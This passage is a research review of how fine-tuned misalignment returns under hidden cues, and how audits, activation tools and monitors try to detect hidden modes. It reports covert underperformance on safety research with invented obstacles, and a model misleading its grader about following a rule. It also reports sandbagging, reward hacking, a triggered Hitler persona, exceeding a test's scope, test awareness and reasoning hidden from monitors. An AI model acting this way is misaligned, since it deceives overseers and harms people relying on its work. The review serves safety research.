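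In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. In a fifth, none of the prompts made the base model Qwen 2 hack before training, yet they still reduced the hacking it learned. The usual explanation fits this case least well, although a prompt could make hacking more likely without producing any in a sample of answers.

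Inoculation is also sensitive to wording. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct protected it from sycophancy much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Wichers and colleagues also checked six models and found that inoculation made two of them more willing to misbehave on request.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tried inoculation in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, where models that learn to hack their rewards can become misaligned in other ways. Inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, 23% to 45% of answers were still hacks after inoculation. The first result measures the misalignment that follows from hacking and the second measures hacking itself,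 so they don't conflict. MacDiarmid and colleagues also ran their tests without the inoculation prompt, so we can't tell from the reduction what would happen if the prompt came back.

### What comes back with the right cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested several treatments that seem to prevent emergent misalignment. After applying each one, they put cues from training back into the test prompts. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of poisonous fish recipes and safe recipes for other food. The model then answered the standard questions normally. But when they changed the user in a prompt from someone bored on a road trip to someone bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers for the main treatments.

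| Treatment | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | sea-related questions | 0% | 1.4–8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chats | GPT-4o | reply as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chats | GPT-4.1 | reply as a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | reply as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
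| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | request for class materials | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Inoculation against a Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | the inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

Mixing benign data into the training set gives the clearest example of a behaviour staying hidden. When Dubiński and colleagues raised the share of insecure code from 20% to 90%, GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the cue present rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%. The benign chats kept misalignment from appearing in the standard test but did little to reduce the misalignment that the cue triggered.

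Benign training afterwards came much closer to removing the behaviour. The 0.41% rate is about 10 of 2,400 answers, since the test asked three models eight questions 100 times each. The teaching result qualifies the earlier finding that insecure code is harmless if the user asks for it. In GPT-4.1, some misalignment still appeared when a cue was present, although the rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

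The last row of the table comes from a dataset with 90 answers that match facts from Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner, and 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format of those 90 answers. After Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked, well above the rate without inoculation.

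The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought back the Hitler persona at a substantial rate. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back at rates ranging from 0% in some models to 90% in others. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to it had this effect, so it is hard to predict how many prompts will still trigger the persona after inoculation.

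Some triggers look harmless. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers when told to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not when given the same instruction, so the instruction alone can't be the cause.

Part of the contrast with Anthropic's results may come from which model wrote the training answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which it should already be more likely to produce than another model's. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt with an instruction to do so. When they restored this prompt for the standard questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

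Training on written reasoning may also help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the restored prompt was 18.4% after training on answers produced without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers that included reasoning. But it was 6.3% when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and deleted the reasoning text before training, so most of the improvement came from something else about those answers or their format.

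Conditional misalignment also appears in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their reward-hacking models safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Predicting the triggers

Prompts with opposite meanings can have the same effect, so their wording is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) instead compared the hidden states that prompts produce inside the network, in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of harmful advice, using the "malicious, evil" inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the inoculation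 prompt was restored.

For each of many other system prompts t, they recorded the activation h at the last token before the reply. They compared it with μ, the average activation at that position across the inoculated training examples:

similarity of t = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

This similarity predicted how much misalignment each prompt brought back, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity between the prompts' texts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. Li and colleagues had found a related pattern for questions. Answers were more harmful when the network's internal representation of the question was closer to those of the training data.

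In models inoculated against capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92, while the correlation for text similarity was slightly negative. An instruction not to use capitals shares much of its wording with the inoculation prompt but asks for the opposite. However, Kwon and colleagues used the layer with the highest correlation, which for capitals was at or near the end of the network. Activations there largely determine the next token, so similar activations may only show that the reply is about to begin in capitals.

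The misalignment result is more informative because the best layers were well before the output. But a prompt that asks for bad advice can make any obedient model respond harmfully, and is also likely to resemble the training context. Subtracting the original model's misalignment under the same prompt would show how much of the correlation depends on the harmful training. Researchers could test whether the similarity causes the behaviour by steering activations towards and away from μ.

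### An invented token as a boundary

An inoculation prompt made of ordinary words always shares something with other prompts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, therefore added a new token to a model's vocabulary to mark a "quarantine" mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave in this mode and behave well outside it. After teaching the model to chat, they fine-tuned it on risky advice with the new token in the system prompt.

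They then tested the model without the token. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers to new requests for advice and on six broader tests. The baseline model was fine-tuned with the same prompts but was not given the documents, and its vocabulary didn't include the new token.

| Model and test prompt | Requests for advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, neutral prompt | 49% | 41% |
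| Quarantine model, neutral prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine model, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Quarantine model, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine model, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved misalignment under a neutral prompt, but nearly all of this reduction disappeared when the prompt contained the ordinary word "quarantine". Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the same prompts had produced almost no misalignment. The word probably had this effect because the documents could only explain the new token in ordinary words, which then became linked to the same behaviour.

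Part of the protection doesn't depend on what the token means. O'Brien and colleagues also tried documents in which the mode only made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect. These lowered misalignment by an average of 9 percentage points on advice and 13 on the broader tests, compared with 32 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Using more documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, the rate of misaligned advice was 26% with 300 million tokens of documents and 38% with 1.8 billion.

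Standard inoculation prompting did better than the invented token on advice and about equally well on the broader tests. The token had an advantage when reinforcement learning rewarded only risky advice. With the most varied documents, misalignment outside the quarantine mode stayed low in every run with the token but spread in at least one run with inoculation prompting. When O'Brien and colleagues also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, those instructions became a partial trigger.

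*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the verbal cue with a small added module that produces the unwanted trait during training, and which developers remove before deployment. Across nine setups, this method suppressed the trait better on average than inoculation prompting and left much weaker unexpected triggers, although the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### When is a behaviour removed?

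A clean result on standard tests is too weak a reason to say that developers have removed a behaviour. But it would be too strict to require that no prompt can bring it out, because a model without any harmful training will also misbehave if told to. The original Qwen3-4B, for example, accepted 76.1% of harmful requests when its system prompt told it to accept everything. A better standard compares the treated model with a control model that is as similar as possible but never learned the behaviour:

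residue = rate in the treated model − rate in the control model, with the same cue

"Removed" should mean that almost none of the behaviour remains under any kind of cue tested, and that the treated model doesn't relearn it faster than the control.

The cues should include the training prompt, paraphrases, opposite instructions, and the format and subject of the training data. Activation similarity could help researchers choose them. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses a similar range of tests for a possible repair, in which an inoculated model learns to give its normal replies even when the inoculation prompt is present. Paraphrases matter there because the model could do well on the original prompt by learning only that case.

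In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also tested whether a behaviour returns after further training. In one setup, they taught models to follow planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on correct answers reduced how often GPT-OSS-20B followed the hints from 70.3% to 5.9%. But they found that this kind of fine-tuning often leaves a behaviour easy to reactivate with more training, either on the original bad examples or on unrelated reasoning.

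Their own method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning and starts some practice answers partway through a bad answer, so the model has to learn to recover. It lowered hint-following to 2.0%, and its effect lasted longest in most settings. In Qwen3-4B, however, ordinary fine-tuning withstood heavy retraining on the planted hints better than PEARL did.

A low rate can also mean that the treatment damaged the model. An unlearning method reduced hint-following in Qwen3-4B to 0.6%, but accuracy on the questions with hints fell to 0.7%. Retraining tests also need the control model, since any model will learn to misbehave from enough bad examples. Only a relapse that comes sooner than in the control is evidence that something remained after the treatment.

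Activations can show whether an edit has reached the signal behind a behaviour. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that before any harmful training, Qwen2.5-14B already has a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Three attempts to edit the weights afterwards left the tendency in place. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the signal re-formed within the cleared directions.

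Steering can also test for a remaining tendency, but only if there is a control to compare against. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model, which had never had harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

The evidence shows only that inoculation and data mixing suppress the behaviour under ordinary prompts. The 10,000 benign chats worked better, but those models would still have to pass a retraining test before we could call the behaviour "prevented". That word is more accurate for the persona-preserving penalty in reinforcement learning, because the model hardly ever hacked in the first place.

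## Can internal signals reveal a mode that a model hides?

A behaviour that returns only with the right cue is hard to find without knowing the cue. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and an investigator tries to identify it. They can measure how much internal tools help by comparing investigators who can read or change the model's activations with those who can only talk to it.

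Early auditing games had human investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the target model secretly exploited errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and three of four teams discovered this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the target models deliberately did badly on tests, and the investigators could not identify them just by talking to them. Investigators who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, so these games produce few results.

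### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the investigator instead. They made 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are broad, such as flattering every user, while others need a cue, as in conditional misalignment. For example, one target gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

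Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stricter method. The document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of the test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stricter version.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge found the hidden behaviour among them. It ran 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

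With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the target's internals. They used another language model to write many varied prompts, such as fragments of plain text for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped only with the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. For these targets, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

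Internal signals did help the investigator with some targets. One target is sceptical about regulating AI, but only when it discusses specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 games with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see the target's sparse autoencoder features. Several features concerned AI governance, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, it succeeded in 14 of 16 games. Two of the prompt-writing tools did at least as well, with 15 successes each.

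An investigator can also miss the answer even when a tool produces the right evidence, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one target model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected outputs. Features for the input and output formats of programming contests were active in the model, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

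### Why did honesty steering improve?

One of the internal tools lowered the investigator's success rate across all 56 targets from 35.5% to 22.3%. It showed two versions of each of the target's replies, one normal and one generated with an honesty vector added to the activations. The steered targets often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

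Herbster and colleagues then replaced this vector with their own and applied it using their two boundary rules, which change only the tokens on the dishonest side. They tested both groups of document-trained targets. Their figures for the original benchmark are somewhat higher than those in its current version.

| Investigator's tools | Hidden behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 42–44% |
| Original honesty steering | 35–39% |
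| Honesty steering by Herbster and colleagues | 83–91% |

The examples behind the new vector are much closer to an audit than those behind the original tool, which used more general pairs of honest and dishonest responses. In each of 50 scenarios, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts are identical except for a final instruction to tell the truth or to deflect, and leaving something out counts as dishonest. The resulting direction therefore separates admitting one's own conduct from concealing it.

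The layer also changed, from 40 to 26 out of 80, and selective steering rules replaced the original tool's rule, which added the same vector to every token. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new examples and the selective rules, but their audit doesn't separate their effects.

Their other experiments suggest that the examples and the layer matter more. When a system prompt told Llama to be dishonest, its honesty score was 24 out of 100. Adding the new vector to every token raised the score to 75, compared with 77 and 62 for the selective rules. The selective rules' main advantage was that they did less damage to other abilities. This could still matter in an audit, where the investigator needs coherent answers, so the obvious missing test is the new vector with the old rule in AuditBench.

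It's also unclear how often the new tool produces false confessions. The investigator can make ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. Auditing a model with no planted behaviour would show how often honesty steering leads to a false accusation. Control vectors that disturb the target as much as honesty steering does, as in *SteerCheck*, would show how much of the improvement is specific to honesty. The tool could also be tested on the conversation-trained targets, which were harder for the original tools.

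The honesty vector does work on some deception that nobody planted. Herbster and colleagues had copies of Llama play Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the crew to win. Without steering, the crew won 49% of the time. When the researchers steered only the two impostors towards honesty, the crew won 95% of games with one rule and 80% with the other. However, lying is part of the impostors' role, and they were not trained to conceal it.

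### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Developers usually have a copy of a model from before its latest training, so they can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both copies on 10,000 random web texts and calculated:

d = mean of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

They used a middle layer and took a separate average for each of the first five tokens. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. In one test, they added d to the activations of a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model instead wrote about tripling one's risk and buying high-growth stocks.

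Minder and colleagues then gave an investigator, GPT-5, these steered replies and a list of words corresponding to the differences. After at most five exchanges with the models, it identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best investigator without this information reached 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

The standard for success was low, because naming either the subject or the fact that the advice was bad could be enough. The better-equipped investigator gave a largely correct and detailed description for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other. An auditor who learns only that a model's training concerned medicine knows where to look, but can't tell whether the model will mislead patients.

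The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can fit the data better by becoming more likely to produce text about baking whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along d with the original model's. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

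If the traces come from narrow training data, behaviours that arise in ordinary training may leave much weaker ones, which is a serious objection to auditing games. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training, and the traces of narrow training mostly disappeared when the data was more varied. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, their targets may be easier to audit than models whose problems arose naturally. High success rates with planted behaviours are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well these tools would work in a real audit.

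Comparison can still be useful despite this objection. Emergent misalignment, for example, can occur when a developer adds a narrow dataset without realising the danger, and the traces should be strongest in such cases. A mode that develops over long and varied reinforcement learning would be much harder to find.

### Turning activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoder features and lists of words still leave the investigator to work out what they mean together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from that text alone.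 With ĥ as the reconstruction, training reduces the error, and the researchers report the share of the variation that the text preserves:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

share explained = 1 − error / average of ‖h − mean of h‖²

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their mean and the average error is 0.3, the text preserves 70% of the variation. In practice, it preserved between 60% and 80%.

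This score doesn't reward text for being readable or true. The two parts could in principle develop a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries of ordinary text and then penalised large departures from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

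Anthropic has used the method in audits before releasing models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was treating Russian as the user's first language well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and confirmed this by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Unlike in an auditing game, nobody had planted this behaviour.

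In another audit, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule of a training task and added a misleading statement that it had followed the rule. Its written output didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions of its activations did, and they presented the statement as a way to mislead the grader. This case has less independent confirmation, but a simpler experiment with Opus 4.6 showed that such descriptions can correspond to something that affects behaviour. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of an activation in the system prompt, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Adding that vector at a single token made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did.

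The Jacobian lens gives only single words, such as the "fictional" and "disclaimer" that appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had left its usual character. Such words can alert an auditor to a change of mode. A full sentence can also describe whom the model is trying to mislead and how, but this detail is useful only if it is correct.

The descriptions regularly mention things that are not in the text, such as a particular king when a passage is about his dynasty in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were also more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text. A false claim about what the model intends would be much harder to detect.

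The method also helped in an auditing game whose target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from the 2025 game with human teams. The model had been trained on invented documents which said that scoring systems have certain biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and then trained to exploit 47 of them. The investigator had to work out that the model's odd habits were all ways of exploiting these biases. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method's descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools, in both cases without access to the target's training data.

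That is a clear improvement but still a failure in at least 85% of games. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive, while those from two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual habits but not what connected them. An auditor who reads only one layer could miss a motive that is easier to see in another.

The verbaliser also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights may have contained information about the biases. It could therefore describe the motive even if a particular activation contained only weak evidence of it. This matters little for finding a hidden motive, but it weakens any claim about what the target model represented at a given moment. Testing the same verbaliser on activations from a version of the model without the motive would show how often the biases appear in its output anyway.

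### Test awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This recognition counts as a behavioural mode only if the model then behaves differently across many kinds of task, because a model can recognise a test and still act as usual. Auditors therefore need to measure both whether a model recognises a test and how its behaviour changes when it does.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and searching its text, the simplest way to measure suspicion, would miss this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore chose 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a judge read descriptions of the activations at those tokens. A response counted as test-aware if any description referred to a test. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test,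 but according to one description, the situation felt constructed to manipulate it.

Anthropic reports signs of test awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, though the model never mentioned this awareness in that test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. Some descriptions named the benchmark, so the model may only have recognised a familiar kind of problem there, which is quite different from suspecting that someone is testing its honesty.

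These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. They also depend on the number of tokens examined. If the judge had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each description, examining 50 tokens per response would produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of responses. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the model's own text revealed, because the sample often missed the few sentences that mentioned a test.

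Comparisons between conditions are more informative. Making the prompts of 11 tests more realistic never increased measured awareness and often reduced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered the model using the difference between its activations on two prompts, one of which stated that the model was being tested. Steering towards that prompt raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and steering away from it lowered measured awareness. Part of this effect is automatic, because steering changes the same activations that the verbaliser describes. But on three tests where the model's output sometimes mentioned a suspicion of being tested, steering away also made such mentions less frequent.

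Steering down also changed conduct in an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), reported in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They planted a mode in a model so that they would know the correct result, training it to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then subtracted a test-awareness vector taken from the model before this training. The model went back to writing code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

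The experiment shows that an auditor can build a useful vector without finding the hidden mode first. But type hints are harmless, and the researchers had deliberately tied them to test awareness. In a real audit, misbehaviour could increase under steering because the model had been hiding it, or because steering had weakened the model's usual restraint. Comparing the results with those from vectors that disturb the model as much as the steering vector does, but are unrelated to tests, would help distinguish these explanations.

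Newer models make this more urgent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model. Internal readouts connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The 43% could include transcripts where the model points out an unrealistic detail as well as transcripts where it decides not to cheat.

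A small experiment with a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a prompt line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. In the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line cut it only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have cheated less because it took the line to mean that the user would disapprove, rather than because it was hiding a tendency to cheat.

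Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Replaying the scenario with the newer models' test-awareness signal steered down could provide evidence. If the steering demonstrably reduced their test awareness and they still behaved well, better training would be the more likely explanation.

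### When the written reasoning reveals less

Developers also monitor models in use, usually by having another AI system review a model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

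One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a mathematics test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so in very long texts. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

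Test awareness adds to the problem. In 96% of cases, a version of Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested before its release considered that it might be in an alignment test. When suspicion is that common, there are too few responses without it for auditors to rely on comparing them with the rest. They would have to make their tests more realistic or change the model's suspicion by intervening on its internal signals.

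Activations should become more useful for monitoring as written reasoning becomes less useful. But natural language autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Anthropic considers this too much computation for reading every token of a long transcript. Probes need much less computation, but a developer must choose in advance what they detect. One practical arrangement would be to run probes all the time and use the slower tools only on the responses that the probes flag. This would still miss a mode that nobody had thought to train a probe for.

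One example of a hidden mode is GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on some safety research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during this work. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. It didn't disclose the underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two framings.

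The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Unlike in an auditing game, nobody chose the behaviour, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. The training was also far broader than the narrow fine-tuning that leaves such clear traces.

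Internal tools could still narrow down the cause. Because the gap grew during training, researchers could compare activations under the two framings in copies of the model saved at different stages, and look for the part of the difference that grew along with the gap. A comparison at only one stage would mostly show that the prompts mention different kinds of research. Researchers could then remove the part that grew from the model's activations as it works on safety tasks. If that part was causing the poor work, the completion rate should rise towards 16%, or the model should start refusing openly, while its work on capabilities tasks stays the same.
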